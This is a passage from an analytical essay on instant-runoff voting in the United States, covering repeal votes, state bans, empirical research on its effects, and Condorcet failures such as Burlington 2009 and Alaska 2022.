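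Opponents put repeal on the ballot in 2024. It failed by 743 votes, 160,973 to 160,230, and a recount confirmed the result. *Report Explores Partisan Preferences Toward Ranked Choice Voting*, from the University of Illinois's Institute of Government and Public Affairs, says supporters of IRV spent $14.6 million, many times what the repeal campaign spent. It also found that a district's support for repeal closely tracked its vote for Donald Trump.

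Repeal was on the ballot again in November 2026, backed mainly by Republicans. The argument was partly about the Senate race between Peltola and the incumbent, Republican Dan Sullivan. A retired teacher also named Dan Sullivan had advanced from the open primary. Republicans accused Democratic operatives of recruiting him to confuse voters, which Peltola denied knowing about. The Justice Department sued the state over his candidacy, and Trump called IRV a "TOTAL DEMOCRAT SCAM". *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) reports that repeal's supporters also complained of long-shot candidates reaching the general election and stronger ones withdrawing after the primary. Defenders stressed the choice that open primaries give voters and the disclosure rules that repeal would have removed.

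Alaska voters rejected repeal by 54% to 46% in 2026. Huang (2026) notes in *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, written for FairVote, that this was a larger share than any statewide candidate received. The margin was also the widest of the three since 2020. Peltola and the Democratic candidate for governor won majorities of first choices. Begich, now the Republican congressman, led on first choices and won the House race in the IRV count by 51.35% to 48.65%. IRV did not change who won any of the three races, which may have made it harder to blame for the results.

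Other explanations are at least as plausible. Democrats did well across the country in 2026, and IGPA's findings suggest that IRV does better when Democrats do. The wording of the question may also have helped, because unsure people who vote No in a repeal referendum are voting to keep IRV. The status quo bias that makes reforms hard to pass can therefore protect them once they are in place. Burlington and Pierce County still repealed IRV, so the protection is probably modest, but Alaska's 2024 result was close enough for even a small effect to matter.

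### City victories and state defeats

IRV has done well in city ballot measures. In *Ranked Choice Voting Continues Momentum on Election Day 2026*, another FairVote article, Mantell (2026) said IRV was on pace to win 36 of its last 38. That count depended on Irvine, California, where IRV led by 51.6% to 48.4% on November 5.

IRV kept its lead in Irvine, with about 53% support in later counts, and the city plans to start using it in 2028. *Irvine puts ranked-choice voting on the November ballot* (Hernández, 2026) reports that council members had worried about the cost because the city has a growing deficit. Longmont, Colorado, adopted IRV by 56.1% to 43.9% in the November 5 count. Honolulu rejected it by 50.5% to 40.6%, with blank ballots probably making up most of the rest. It was one of 20 measures on Honolulu's ballot, so many voters may have given it little thought.

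FairVote's record of 36 wins covers only votes held in cities, so it leaves out the two Washington State counties that rejected IRV in 2022, San Juan with 57% against and Clark with 58%. It also leaves out proposals that failed before reaching the ballot. According to Roth, Albuquerque's council voted 6–3 against IRV in 2026 because of the cost of new systems, staff training and voter education, and similar proposals failed in Vista, California, and Appleton, Wisconsin.

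Statewide measures have done much worse. The next table uses the results in Ballotpedia's *Ranked-choice voting ballot measures*, along with Alaska's 2026 vote. The last column shows the pro-IRV share of the vote, counting votes against a repeal or ban as pro-IRV.

| State and year | What voters were deciding | Share for the pro-IRV side |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska, 2002 | Adopt IRV | 36.3% |
| Maine, 2016 | Adopt IRV | 52.1% |
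| Maine, 2018 | Block a law delaying IRV | 53.9% |
| Massachusetts, 2020 | Adopt IRV | 45.2% |
| Alaska, 2020 | Adopt IRV, open primaries and disclosure rules | 50.6% |
| Nevada, 2022 | Adopt IRV and open primaries (first of two votes) | 52.9% |
| Nevada, 2024 | Adopt IRV and open primaries (second vote) | 47.0% |
| Colorado, 2024 | Adopt IRV and open primaries | 46.5% |
| Idaho, 2024 | Adopt IRV and open primaries | 30.4% |
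| Oregon, 2024 | Adopt IRV | 42.3% |
| Missouri, 2024 | Ban IRV and noncitizen voting | 31.6% |
| Alaska, 2024 | Repeal the 2020 system | 50.1% |
| Alaska, 2026 | Repeal the 2020 system | 54% |

Maine and Alaska are the only states where voters have adopted IRV and kept it. Nevada voters approved an IRV proposal in 2022, but the state constitution required a second vote, and the proposal lost in 2024. Missouri's amendment banning IRV also required voters to be citizens, so its 68% support is poor evidence of how many people wanted the ban. Roth mentions only one other 2026 attempt at a statewide initiative, in Michigan, which fell 200,000 signatures short of qualifying for the ballot.

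A common explanation for the state defeats is that reformers tied IRV to open primaries. This gave opponents more to object to and party organizations a direct reason to fight, since open primaries take away their control over nominations. Cities often have nonpartisan elections already, so they can adopt IRV without changing how parties nominate candidates.

There is little evidence in these results that combining IRV with open primaries reduced support for it. The four proposals to adopt IRV alone won an average of 44.0% of the vote, while the five that included open primaries won 45.5%. In 2024, Oregon's proposal for IRV alone did worse than the combined proposals in Colorado and Nevada. These are few votes in very different states, and the combined proposals may have had bigger budgets, but IRV alone has not been easier to pass. Voters in Montana and South Dakota also rejected open primaries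 in 2024, on measures that did not include IRV.

Partisanship explains more of the variation in support for IRV. IGPA compared votes on IRV in eight states and five municipalities in 2024 and found that opposition was higher where Trump did better. The correlation was 0.66 among the states and stronger with the municipalities included. City campaigns have mostly taken place in Democratic areas. But in all but two of the places, opposition to IRV was higher than expected from Trump's share of the vote, which means many people who voted against Trump also voted against IRV. In Nevada, most counties moved toward the Republicans and against IRV between 2022 and 2024.

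Opinion on IRV divides less clearly along party lines among party leaders than among voters. Griffiths (2026) reports in *It's Official* that both parties' national committees oppose it. In August 2026 the Democratic committee was preparing to vote on banning IRV from the party's 2028 presidential primaries, even in states where voters had approved it. Officials of both parties may therefore oppose a statewide campaign, but they have less reason to care how a city elects its council.

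In *Are Happy Days Here Again for Electoral Reform?* (2026), the reform campaigner Kyle Bailey puts more of the blame on the campaigns. He argues that reformers could have avoided every defeat in 2024 by building coalitions for longer and fitting each proposal to its state before going to the ballot. His claim is hard to check because nobody knows how a more patient campaign in Idaho would have done, but it helps explain the cities' success. A local group usually needs a sympathetic council or a lot of volunteers to get a measure onto a city's ballot, so the least promising cities never vote on one. A well-funded statewide campaign can pay people to collect signatures whether or not the state is ready.

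These explanations all limit what we can conclude about IRV's appeal from its record in cities. IRV wins where it has local allies, sympathetic voters and weak opposition, and its reputation as the fastest-growing reform has not been enough to win a state without them.

### State bans

While cities were adopting IRV, other states were making it illegal. Nineteen states had banned it by the end of October 2026.

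| Year | New bans | States |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | Florida, Tennessee |
| 2023 | 3 | Idaho, Montana, South Dakota |
| 2024 | 6 | Alabama, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, Oklahoma |
| 2025 | 6 | Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas, North Dakota, West Virginia, Wyoming |
| 2026 | 2 | Indiana, Ohio |

Voters approved Missouri's ban, and legislatures passed the others. Ballotpedia's *Ohio becomes second state this year to ban ranked-choice voting* (2026) says Republicans controlled the legislature and the governor's office in 17 of the 19 states with bans. The other two, Kansas and Kentucky, had Republican legislatures and Democratic governors. A few Democrats, including three Ohio legislators, have supported bans, but most have voted against them.

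Supporters of the bans usually say IRV is too complicated. Alabama's governor, Kay Ivey, called it a "complicated and confusing method of voting" when she signed her state's ban, according to The Federalist's *Ivey Signs Legislation To Keep Ranked-Choice Voting From 'Confusing' Voters* (2024). In Ohio, Representative Sharon Ray said some counties would have to replace their voting machines. Another Ohio Republican, Ron Ferguson, said a ban "ensures one person, one vote", as WYSU's *DeWine signs bill banning Ohio communities from using ranked choice voting* (2026) reports. The Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative group, says in *The Status of Ranked-Choice Voting Nationwide* that IRV delays results, leads officials to discard ballots and comes almost entirely from the left.

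Some of these objections are reasonable, since IRV ballots produce more mistakes and the results are harder to check. But confusion cannot be the whole reason for the bans, because politicians seem less concerned about it when ranked ballots solve a problem for them. Alabama, Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi all send ranked ballots to military and overseas voters in federal elections that might need a runoff, because there isn't time to mail a second ballot. Louisiana's ban makes an exception for these ballots. Indiana's Republican Party used ranked ballots to choose its candidate for attorney general in 2020, six years before a Republican legislature banned them.

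Opponents of the bans ask why states need to outlaw a system few of their cities use. Mia Lewis of Common Cause Ohio, which campaigns for easier access to voting, told legislators that the ban would stop local governments from trying a system that might suit them better. Because Ohio's constitution protects cities' right to choose their own election methods, the legislature also added a financial penalty. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Ranked choice voting prohibited* (2026), a city or county that adopts IRV loses its share of the state's local government fund.

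The bans matter for the argument about unity because most seem to prohibit IRV by name. Iowa, Louisiana and Ohio prohibit "ranked choice voting or instant runoff voting", and Indiana prohibits "ranked choice voting". Those phrases do not describe approval voting or STAR, though other state laws may require voters to choose only one candidate. A Condorcet method would be more likely to fall under these bans because it uses a ranked ballot, especially if reformers followed Ogren's suggestion and called it "Equal Ranked Choice Voting".

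IRV's fame helps reformers agree on what to propose, but it also makes it easier for opponents to ban the system by name. In most of the 19 states with bans, reformers who choose IRV must first win a repeal, while those who prefer approval voting or STAR may not need to.

### Approval voting in Fargo and St. Louis

North Dakota is the clearest exception. In 2018 its largest city, Fargo, became the first American city to adopt approval voting, with about 64% of voters in favor. The state government later abolished the system, even though it was simple to use.

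Ben Koppelman, a Republican legislator from neighboring West Fargo, first tried to ban approval voting in 2023. Governor Doug Burgum, also a Republican, vetoed the bill as a state infringement on local control. The House voted to override the veto, but the Senate did not. Koppelman tried again in 2025, arguing that approval voting favors "vanilla" candidates who avoid hard stances, according to KFGO, a Fargo radio station. The secretary of state wanted uniform elections across North Dakota. The new governor, Kelly Armstrong, signed the 2025 bill, which prohibits both approval voting and IRV.

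Armstrong said the state needed an "easy-to-understand voter experience" (The Federalist, *North Dakota Becomes 15th State To Prohibit Ranked-Choice Voting In Elections*, 2025). Approval voting seems to meet that standard. Fargo's mayor, Tim Mahoney, said "the people of Fargo liked approval voting", but he accepted the legislature's decision.

The history of the bill suggests that IRV's unpopularity with Republicans was not what hurt approval voting. Koppelman first targeted Fargo's approval voting system, and no North Dakota city was using IRV. A simpler rule can attract the same opposition as IRV once somebody uses it, so switching to approval voting may not protect reformers from the bans for long.

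St. Louis, Missouri, adopted approval voting in 2020 with 68% of the vote, for primaries that send two candidates to a general election. Missouri's 2024 amendment prohibits ranking candidates, which approval voting doesn't involve, and exempts cities that already had a two-stage nonpartisan system. Only St. Louis qualified for the exemption, which doesn't help Missouri cities that want to adopt IRV. St. Louis used approval voting again in its March 2025 mayoral primary.

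## What instant-runoff voting changed compared with plurality

Reformers who win referendums and avoid bans still need IRV to improve on plurality. Campaigners promise fewer elections decided by spoilers, majority winners, more candidates, politer campaigns, higher turnout, and more moderate and diverse winners. American cities have used IRV long enough to check most of these claims, but many of the comparisons are unreliable because cities aren't assigned voting systems at random, and those that choose IRV tend to be progressive.

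### How often the winner changed

IRV can directly change a result only when the candidate with the most first choices loses. FairVote's *Data on RCV* covers 487 American single-winner races since 2004 with at least three candidates. These races divide as follows.

| How the race ended | Races | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone won a majority of first choices | 197 | 40% |
| The first-round leader won in a later round | 259 | 53% |
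| The candidate in second place came back to win | 29 | 6% |
| The candidate in third place came back to win | 2 | 0.4% |

If everyone had cast a plurality vote for their first choice, 456 of the 487 races would have had the same winner. In the other 31, the winner trailed in first choices, but strategic voting under plurality could have elected a few of these candidates too. Some candidates would also have stayed out of the race under plurality, and recounting the ballots cannot show who would have won without them.

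Most of these places also switched from two-round voting, not plurality, and a candidate who finishes second in the first round can also win a runoff. Only the two candidates who won from third place, Malia Cohen in 2010 and Myrna Melgar in 2020, would certainly have missed a top-two runoff with the same first-round votes. Both ran for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, and according to FairVote both would have beaten every rival head-to-head.

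In 11% of the races that went beyond the first round, IRV elected a different candidate than plurality would have. These comebacks usually prevent a spoiled election, as IRV's supporters claim. The IRV winner would typically beat the plurality winner one against one, but would have lost a plurality election because of the other candidates. IRV can have spoilers too, but *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* found them in only three of the 182 races that went beyond the first round (1.6%). In every Alaskan comeback so far, the winner came from the party with the most first choices overall, which suggests that IRV reunited a vote that plurality would have split.

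*Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, a larger study from the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, had similar results. It recounted about 2,000 political elections from the United States, Australia and Scotland under several rules. Its researchers wrote in the Milwaukee Independent that plurality produced a spoiler up to 15 times as often as IRV. That is the most favorable comparison, and it assumes that voters behave the same way under both rules, but even a much smaller ratio would be a large relative improvement.

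IRV reduces a fairly uncommon problem. FairVote's *Plurality wins in the 2024 general election* lists only four US Senate races and four House races that year whose winners lacked a majority. IRV could help more in crowded primaries, where some candidates win nominations with as little as 22% of the vote.

In a survey experiment by the political scientists Joseph Cerrone and Cynthia McClintock, people objected to comeback wins under IRV but not to comeback wins in runoffs or plurality wins without a majority. Ann Arbor and Burlington both repealed IRV after comeback wins, so a system that rarely changes the winner may be easier to keep.

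### Majority winners

IRV often fails to produce the majority it promises. In 95 of the 182 races in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States*, the winner received less than half of all ballots cast. This happened in 57 of the 72 races where the ballot had too few ranks for voters to order every candidate, and in 38 of the 110 where they could. Cohen won the 2010 race with 24.3% of the ballots.

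Even so, on the same ballots, an IRV winner always finishes with at least as many votes as the plurality winner, who is the first-round leader. The count eliminates only the last-place candidate, so the leader can't be eliminated until every other remaining candidate has at least as many votes.

Exhausted ballots seldom seem to affect who wins. *Simpler Than You Think* modeled how voters might have completed their exhausted ballots in 110 elections in New York City, Alaska and Portland, Oregon. In 107 of them, the extra rankings were very unlikely to change the result.

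### More candidates and politer campaigns

Much of the research on IRV's other effects comes from a program organized by New America, a think tank, with partners including Stanford University. It began in 2019, when both sides of the debate were making dramatic claims that few studies had tested. According to *Evaluating the Effects of Ranked-Choice Voting* (Drutman and Strano 2022), the organizers chose 14 proposals, which led to 15 papers. Drutman, who helped run the program, counts 16 projects in a later essay.

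In theory, more people should run under IRV because nobody can accuse them of splitting the vote. The number of council candidates in Minneapolis almost doubled between 2005 and 2013, a period that included the switch to IRV, but the increase could have had other causes. To account for this, Colner's *Running Towards Rankings* used three decades of data from more than 250 cities to compare the change in cities that adopted IRV with the change over the same period in similar cities that did not (difference-in-differences). The number of candidates rose significantly after adoption, but the increase faded in later elections.

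Maine's congressional races followed a similar pattern. Independents ran in both districts in 2018, the first year of IRV, but only the two main parties ran candidates in 2020. The 2020 Senate race was more encouraging. Cerrone and McClintock compared 12 competitive federal elections that year and found that minor candidates did best in Maine's Senate race, where they won a combined 6.6%. However, Maine has a long tradition of independent candidates.

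Races were also closer after New York City and Alaska adopted IRV. *Simpler Than You Think* found that the average margin of victory fell by 9.2 percentage points in New York City's primaries between 2017 and 2021, and by 11.4 points in Alaska's elections between 2020 and 2024. The researchers do not claim that IRV caused this. For example, New York's mayor was running for reelection in 2017, but the office was open in 2021.

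There is stronger evidence that campaigns are more polite under instant-runoff voting. Candidates who want second-choice votes from their rivals' supporters have a reason not to insult those rivals. New America's *Candidates and Campaigns* describes a survey of about 2,400 likely voters after the November 2013 elections. Half lived in three cities with ranked ballots (Minneapolis, St. Paul and Cambridge, Massachusetts) and half in seven similar cities with plurality voting. Voters in the ranked-ballot cities were nearly twice as likely to say that the campaign had been "a lot less negative" than other recent ones. A 2014 survey in the San Francisco Bay Area found smaller differences in the same direction.

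In a survey of 200 candidates who ran between 2011 and 2013, 29% of those in IRV cities said their opponents had portrayed them negatively, compared with 40% elsewhere. The researcher Martha Kropf found that newspaper articles about campaigns used more positive words in IRV cities, but that candidates' tweets were more positive in plurality cities.

These results come from local elections, which are usually mild, and most voters in the plurality cities were also satisfied with how candidates had behaved. Jesse Clark, who studied Maine's 2018 congressional races, found that outside groups spent more attacking candidates there than in similar districts, though the difference disappeared when the districts were matched another way. IRV probably makes city campaigns somewhat friendlier, but there is little sign that it does so in races that could decide control of Congress.

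### Turnout

The main advocates of IRV make only modest claims about its effect on turnout. Hutchinson, in *Ranked Choice Voting and Voter Turnout*, acknowledges that some studies find an increase and others find little or no effect.

*Does ranked choice Voting Increase voter turnout and mobilization* (2024), by Dowling, Tolbert, Micatka and Donovan, reports one of the most positive results. It used records of individual voters and concluded that people in places with IRV were more likely to vote in local elections and to hear from campaigns. FairVote reports the difference in turnout as 17%. A summary by the campaign group CalRCV, *Does Ranked Choice Voting Increase Voter Turnout and Mobilization* (2024), gives the underlying figures as 12.8% and 10.6%, a gap of about two percentage points. A follow-up, *Is Ranked‐Choice Voting Associated With Turnout Across Race/Ethnic Groups* (2025), found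 that turnout was, if anything, higher in IRV cities for every racial and ethnic group it examined.

Both studies compare places that use IRV with places that don't, and turnout in the two groups may have differed all along. Studies that follow cities over time handle this better. *Does Ranked Choice Voting Affect Turnout*, a student thesis, used difference-in-differences on mayoral elections and found no significant increase in turnout. McDaniel (2019), in *Electoral Rules and Voter Turnout in Mayoral Elections*, reports that earlier studies of one or a few cities had found either no effect or a small fall. The R Street Institute, in *The Alaska System and Its Effect on Voter Turnout*, calls the effect in Alaska "largely negligible".

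Turnout rises much more when IRV replaces a second election. David Kimball and Joseph Anthony estimated in 2016 that turnout in IRV general elections was ten percentage points higher than in the primaries and runoffs they replaced. The gain comes from deciding the whole contest on the day when most people vote, so a city that already elects its mayor in a single plurality election should not expect it.

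A field experiment suggests that IRV might also encourage people to keep voting. In Liu's *Vote to Give* (2024), people voted in contests between charities, some under plurality and others under IRV. Those who had used IRV were up to 11 percentage points more likely to vote in later contests, depending on which charities were competing. Choosing a charity is very different from choosing a mayor, but the experiment avoids the main weakness of the city studies, which is that local politics could explain their results.

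### Moderate winners

Supporters expect IRV to favor moderates, who can attract second choices from both sides. Two papers in the New America program examined this, and one found a benefit for moderates while the other found no difference.

Arjun Vishwanath found that in nine cities, IRV had no apparent effect on the ideological makeup of city councils or on how their members voted. All nine cities were progressive, so there may have been few conservatives to moderate.

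Alaska is a better place to look, because both parties compete there. According to FairVote, Glenn Wright, Benjamin Reilly and David Lublin concluded in 2025 that the state's new system had produced more moderate winners and more moderate policy, and that majorities including both parties had formed in both houses of the legislature. But Alaska adopted its open top-four primary at the same time as instant-runoff voting. A moderate Republican who would once have lost a party primary can now reach the general election, which might have helped moderates even with a plurality vote in November. Coalitions across party lines had also formed in Alaska's legislature before the change.

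Other researchers expect IRV to do little for moderates where voters are most divided. Nathan Atkinson, Edward Foley and Scott Ganz found that IRV tends to elect candidates further from a state's median voter than other ways of counting ranked ballots do, especially in polarized states. Atkinson told the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024) that advocates' claims often contradicted what researchers had known for decades. The finding is a reason to prefer a Condorcet method if one is available, but it doesn't show that IRV is worse than plurality, because it compares IRV with other ranked methods.

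### Women and minority winners

Sarah John, Haley Smith and Elizabeth Zack compared elections from 1995 to 2014 in 11 California cities, four of which adopted IRV. They estimated that adoption raised the share of candidates from racial or ethnic minorities from 17.2% to 25.6%, while the share in the other cities fell from 12.0% to 11.4%. The share of women running did not rise significantly, but women became more likely to win. Because only four cities adopted IRV, all of them around San Francisco Bay, these results are weak evidence for what would happen in the rest of the country.

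RepresentWomen, which campaigns for more women in office, found in 2020 that women held 46% of the mayoralties decided by IRV and 23% of the others. This national gap is weaker evidence that IRV helps women win than it appears, because progressive cities are more likely both to adopt IRV and to elect women.

Most of the New America papers found no effect of single-winner IRV on minority representation. In an experiment by Melody Crowder-Meyer, Shana Kushner Gadarian and Jessica Trounstine, voters penalized candidates of color about equally under IRV and plurality. None of the papers found the harm to minority voters or candidates that opponents of IRV had predicted. The multi-winner form was much better for minority representation, because a group with a quarter of the votes can win a seat without being a majority anywhere.

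### A century of IRV in Australia

American evidence covers two decades at most, and parties may need longer to adapt. Australia adopted IRV for its House of Representatives in 1918, when farmers' candidates had begun to split the conservative vote. IRV has dealt with that problem well. The two main conservative parties, now the Liberals and the Nationals, can run against each other in the same district without splitting the vote and letting Labor win.

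IRV did not lead to a wide range of parties in the House. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, almost nobody from outside Labor and the Liberal–National Coalition won a seat there. Smaller parties and independents have done better since, partly because of IRV. In 2022, six independents defeated Liberal MPs who had led on first choices. But in 2025, candidates from outside the two main groups received about a third of the first choices and won only 13 of the 150 seats.

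Australians also rank candidates for the Senate, whose members represent whole states and are elected by the single transferable vote. In 2025, parties outside the two main groups, together with one independent, won 11 of the 40 Senate seats at stake (28%), compared with 9% of the seats in the House of Representatives on the same day. Since both houses use ranked ballots, the most likely explanation for the difference is that each state elects several senators at a time.

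Australia is only one country, and it requires people to vote. Santucci (2021), in *Variants of Ranked‐Choice Voting from a Strategic Perspective*, points out that nowhere else has kept IRV for legislative elections for many decades. Most other countries with ranked ballots introduced them to manage parties that already existed. Some Americans hope that IRV will create new parties, but it has no record of doing so.

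### Lee Drutman's change of mind

Drutman, a political scientist at New America, was one of IRV's best-known supporters. He first wrote about it in 2016, when Maine was about to vote on it, and came to believe it might weaken a two-party system in which each side treats the other as a mortal threat. In *How I updated my views on ranked choice voting*, he describes reading the program's papers in the hope that they would confirm this. Paper after paper suggested that IRV was "fine" but would not change much. He looked for flaws in the research, questioned the researchers and found their answers convincing. His last article in favor of IRV appeared in June 2021.

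Drutman now calls IRV "a marginal and limited intervention". He still recommends it for primaries and nonpartisan local elections, where many candidates run and voters are less divided. For other elections, he objects that the winner is nearly always the same as under plurality and that new parties have not formed. One of the program's experiments supports his emphasis on parties. Sean Fischer, Amber Hye-Yon Lee and Yphtach Lelkes found that IRV narrowed the gap between winners' and losers' views of how fair an election was, but reduced hostility between parties only as the number of parties grew.

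Drutman would therefore put two other reforms first. He favors open-list proportional representation, in which voters can choose among a party's candidates. For single-winner offices such as governor, he prefers fusion voting, in which several parties can nominate the same candidate. A small party can then show how many votes it contributed without running a spoiler, and bargain with the candidate it helped elect.

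The case for proportional representation is strong, as Australia's Senate illustrates. The case for fusion is weaker. Drutman admits that he may be wrong and that we would learn more about fusion if more places used it. New York has allowed fusion for generations, and its small parties have survived, but Democrats and Republicans still win almost every election. Researchers have measured the effects of IRV and found them small. Drutman prefers fusion, whose effects they have barely measured.

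### How defenders of IRV reply

Supporters of IRV mostly answer that proportional representation is not available. In a discussion of John Q's *Final Five And U.S. Competitiveness* (2026) on the blog Crooked Timber, a Wisconsin campaigner said that many people in the movement, including the campaigner, would prefer proportional representation. But Wisconsin's constitution bans districts with several representatives, so they promote an open top-five primary with IRV as an improvement they can win. Fusion would not require such districts, so this reply does not answer Drutman's argument about governors and senators.

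Jerry Cayford, whose essay had prompted the discussion, went further, arguing that the fear of spoilers protects the two parties from competition, so they don't need to serve the public. Without that fear, he argued, politicians will behave differently even if the same ones keep winning. If he is right, counting comeback wins misses most of the benefit.

Cayford's argument fits the friendlier local campaigns, but not Vishwanath's finding that councilors voted the same way as before or the rapid disappearance of independents from Maine's congressional races. Drutman concedes that reforms can take years to have an effect. Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform* (2024) is more optimistic and associates IRV with less polarized rhetoric, more moderate candidates and winners more willing to work with other parties. Its evidence comes from the few places that have used IRV,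 and the most promising of them, Alaska, also changed its primaries.

### The size of the gain

IRV is very probably better than plurality, but not by much. Suppose a city holds ten races with three or more candidates every four years. At the American rate of comebacks, about 6%, IRV would elect a different person roughly once every six years, usually someone whom more voters preferred to the plurality winner. The city would probably also get slightly more civil campaigns and, if it dropped a separate runoff or primary, a larger electorate. Any effect on moderation or on who holds office is too uncertain to count on. Australia's record suggests that IRV alone would bring few new parties into the legislature.

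This is enough to meet the requirement that the first reform be a real improvement, since nobody has found a large harm to offset it. But it makes the bargain less attractive to reformers who are asked to give up their own favorite system. The less IRV improves on plurality, the bigger its advantage in winning campaigns has to be. Supporters of proportional representation, who want more parties in the legislature, have the least to gain from IRV.

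## How much accuracy instant-runoff voting gives up

Reformers who settle for IRV get a modest improvement on plurality but give up the further gain a more accurate rule would have brought. Measuring that loss requires a definition of an accurate result. Voting theorists mostly use two, one based on majorities and the other on voter satisfaction.

### Condorcet efficiency and voter satisfaction efficiency

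Condorcet efficiency is the share of elections in which a rule elects the Condorcet winner, counting only elections that have one. The website Accurate Democracy credits the term to the voting theorist Merrill. Every Condorcet method scores 100% by definition. The measure therefore shows how often IRV departs from a Condorcet method, but it is not independent evidence that the Condorcet winner should win.

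Voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) uses a numerical score for how satisfied each voter would be with each candidate. It compares a voting rule's winners with a randomly chosen winner and with the candidate who would give voters the most total satisfaction.

VSE = (rule's winner − random winner) ÷ (best winner − random winner)

Each term is the average satisfaction over many elections. A rule that always elects the best candidate scores 100%, and one that does no better than choosing a candidate at random scores 0%.

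If the STAR scores (5, 3 and 0) of the 100 voters who chose among L, C and R measure their satisfaction, the totals are C 350, L 227 and R 223. A random winner would average 266.7. IRV elected R, so its VSE for this one election is (223 − 266.7) ÷ (350 − 266.7), or −52%. Plurality elected L, and its VSE is −48%. Both are negative because a random winner would have satisfied voters more on average. A rule that elected the best candidate in nine elections like this one and R in the tenth would still have a VSE of about 85%, so a rule with a VSE in the 80s can still occasionally produce a result as bad as this one.

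The two measures can also favor different candidates. Suppose 51 voters give A a 5 and B a 4, while 49 give B a 5 and A a 0. A is the Condorcet winner by 51 to 49, but B has a total of 449 to A's 255. Someone who thinks a bare majority should always get its way will trust Condorcet efficiency, while someone who cares how strongly people feel will prefer VSE. Researchers can't observe the satisfaction that VSE measures, but they can identify a Condorcet winner from ranked ballots, so Condorcet efficiency is the only one of the two they can calculate directly from real IRV elections.

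### Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in 2022

In the two best-known American failures of instant-runoff voting, the method eliminated a third-place candidate who would have beaten either finalist head-to-head. The ballot records are detailed enough to recount every head-to-head matchup.

In Burlington's mayoral race, the last three candidates were the Republican Kurt Wright with 3,297 votes, the Progressive Bob Kiss with 2,982 and the Democrat Andy Montroll with 2,554. Among Wright's voters, 1,513 ranked Montroll above Kiss and 495 ranked Kiss above Montroll. Adding these to each candidate's own votes puts Montroll ahead of Kiss, 4,067 to 3,477. The Alaska totals, from the mathematician Jeanne Clelland's *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, come from the same kind of sum.

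| Election | Pairing | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | Montroll against Kiss | 4,067 to 3,477 |
| | Montroll against Wright | 4,597 to 3,668 |
| | Kiss against Wright (the actual final) | 4,314 to 4,064 |
| Alaska US House, August 2022 | Begich against Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 |
| | Begich against Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 |
| | Peltola against Palin (the actual final) | 91,266 to 86,026 |

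Begich's 87,859 votes are only 47% of the 188,582 ballots because 21,272 people ranked Palin and nobody else, and so gave no preference between Begich and Peltola. Among Palin voters who ranked a second choice, Begich led Peltola by nine to one, so his lead would almost certainly have been wider if the others had ranked one too.

IRV left most of the relevant rankings uncounted, including those of the 47,407 Peltola voters and 34,049 Palin voters who had put Begich second.

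In Burlington, Kiss could have lost by getting more first choices. If 750 of Wright's supporters had moved Kiss to the top of their ballots, the count would have eliminated Wright instead of Montroll, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927. In Alaska, 5,400 people who ranked Palin first and Begich second would have got a result they preferred by not voting. Without their ballots, Palin would have come third, and Begich would have won instead of their last choice.

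None of this is evidence for plurality, which would have done worse than IRV in Burlington and the same in Alaska. With the same first-choice votes, plurality would have elected Wright in Burlington, who lost to both Montroll and Kiss head-to-head, and Peltola in Alaska, who also won under IRV. Unlike plurality, IRV can never elect a candidate who would lose to every rival head-to-head, because an IRV winner has to win the final pairing.

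### How often the Condorcet winner loses

The most careful count of American failures is the one that Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune made for *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States*. It includes 182 races that went beyond the first round, and all but one, a 2021 Minneapolis city council race, had a Condorcet winner. IRV elected that candidate in all but two of the 181, Burlington and Alaska, for a failure rate of 1.1%. Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that another 100 or more races ended in the first round. IRV always elects the Condorcet winner in those races, because a candidate with a majority of first choices beats every other candidate head-to-head. Including them brings the rate below 1%.

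Other data give similar results. *BallotRank* (2026) covers 538 American ranked-ballot elections, of which 536 had a Condorcet winner, and discusses two in which IRV did not elect that candidate. Chang-Geun Song built 1,022 artificial elections from preferences reported in German opinion surveys. Only one had no Condorcet winner, and IRV and Condorcet methods disagreed in 26 (2.5%). Researchers who generated tens of thousands of elections from American Psychological Association ballots also found that IRV very rarely failed to elect the Condorcet winner.

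In FairVote's data, IRV changed the plurality result in about 11% of the American races that went beyond the first round. *How to Improve Ranked-Choice Voting and Democracy* (Maskin, 2022) gives a figure of about 12% for Australia. A Condorcet method would have changed about one more result in every hundred of those American races. So on the ballots people actually cast, moving from plurality to IRV gets reformers roughly nine-tenths of the gain in accuracy that a Condorcet method would.

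A weakness of the estimate is that the ballots come from elections held under IRV. Centrists who expect IRV to eliminate them may not run, and an election without them will not appear in the records as a failure.

### Why close three-way races go wrong

A Condorcet winner who reaches IRV's final round always wins it, so IRV can fail to elect that candidate only by eliminating them earlier. This requires an unusual combination of votes. With three candidates left, the Condorcet winner must have the fewest votes, neither rival can have a majority, and enough of each rival's supporters must prefer the Condorcet winner to the other rival. In most elections, a candidate with that much second-choice support also has many first choices.

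The combination is much more common where voters are divided into two hostile camps with a candidate in between. Maskin imagines a 2020 presidential election with 45% of voters for Donald Trump, 35% for Bernie Sanders and 20% for Michael Bloomberg, whom both camps rank second. IRV eliminates Bloomberg, although a majority prefers him to each of his rivals. This can happen even when the candidate in between is far behind, as long as neither leader has a majority and each leader's supporters prefer that candidate to the other leader.

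American experience with IRV comes mostly from cities where one party dominates, or from primaries within one party. New York, San Francisco, Minneapolis and Oakland account for 120 of the 182 races in Graham-Squire and McCune's data, and none of those was a Condorcet failure. Alaska, Burlington, Maine and Pierce County, where Republicans and Democrats both had a serious chance of winning, account for only 30 races but both of the failures, a rate of nearly 7%. Grouping the places after seeing where the failures happened exaggerates the contrast, and two cases can't establish a rate. But the mechanism would lead one to expect more failures where both parties are competitive, so the overall rate of 1%, which comes mostly from city elections, probably understates the risk in a race for governor or the US Senate, where a failure would matter more. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that Maine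 also uses IRV to allocate its electoral votes for president.

### Simulated elections

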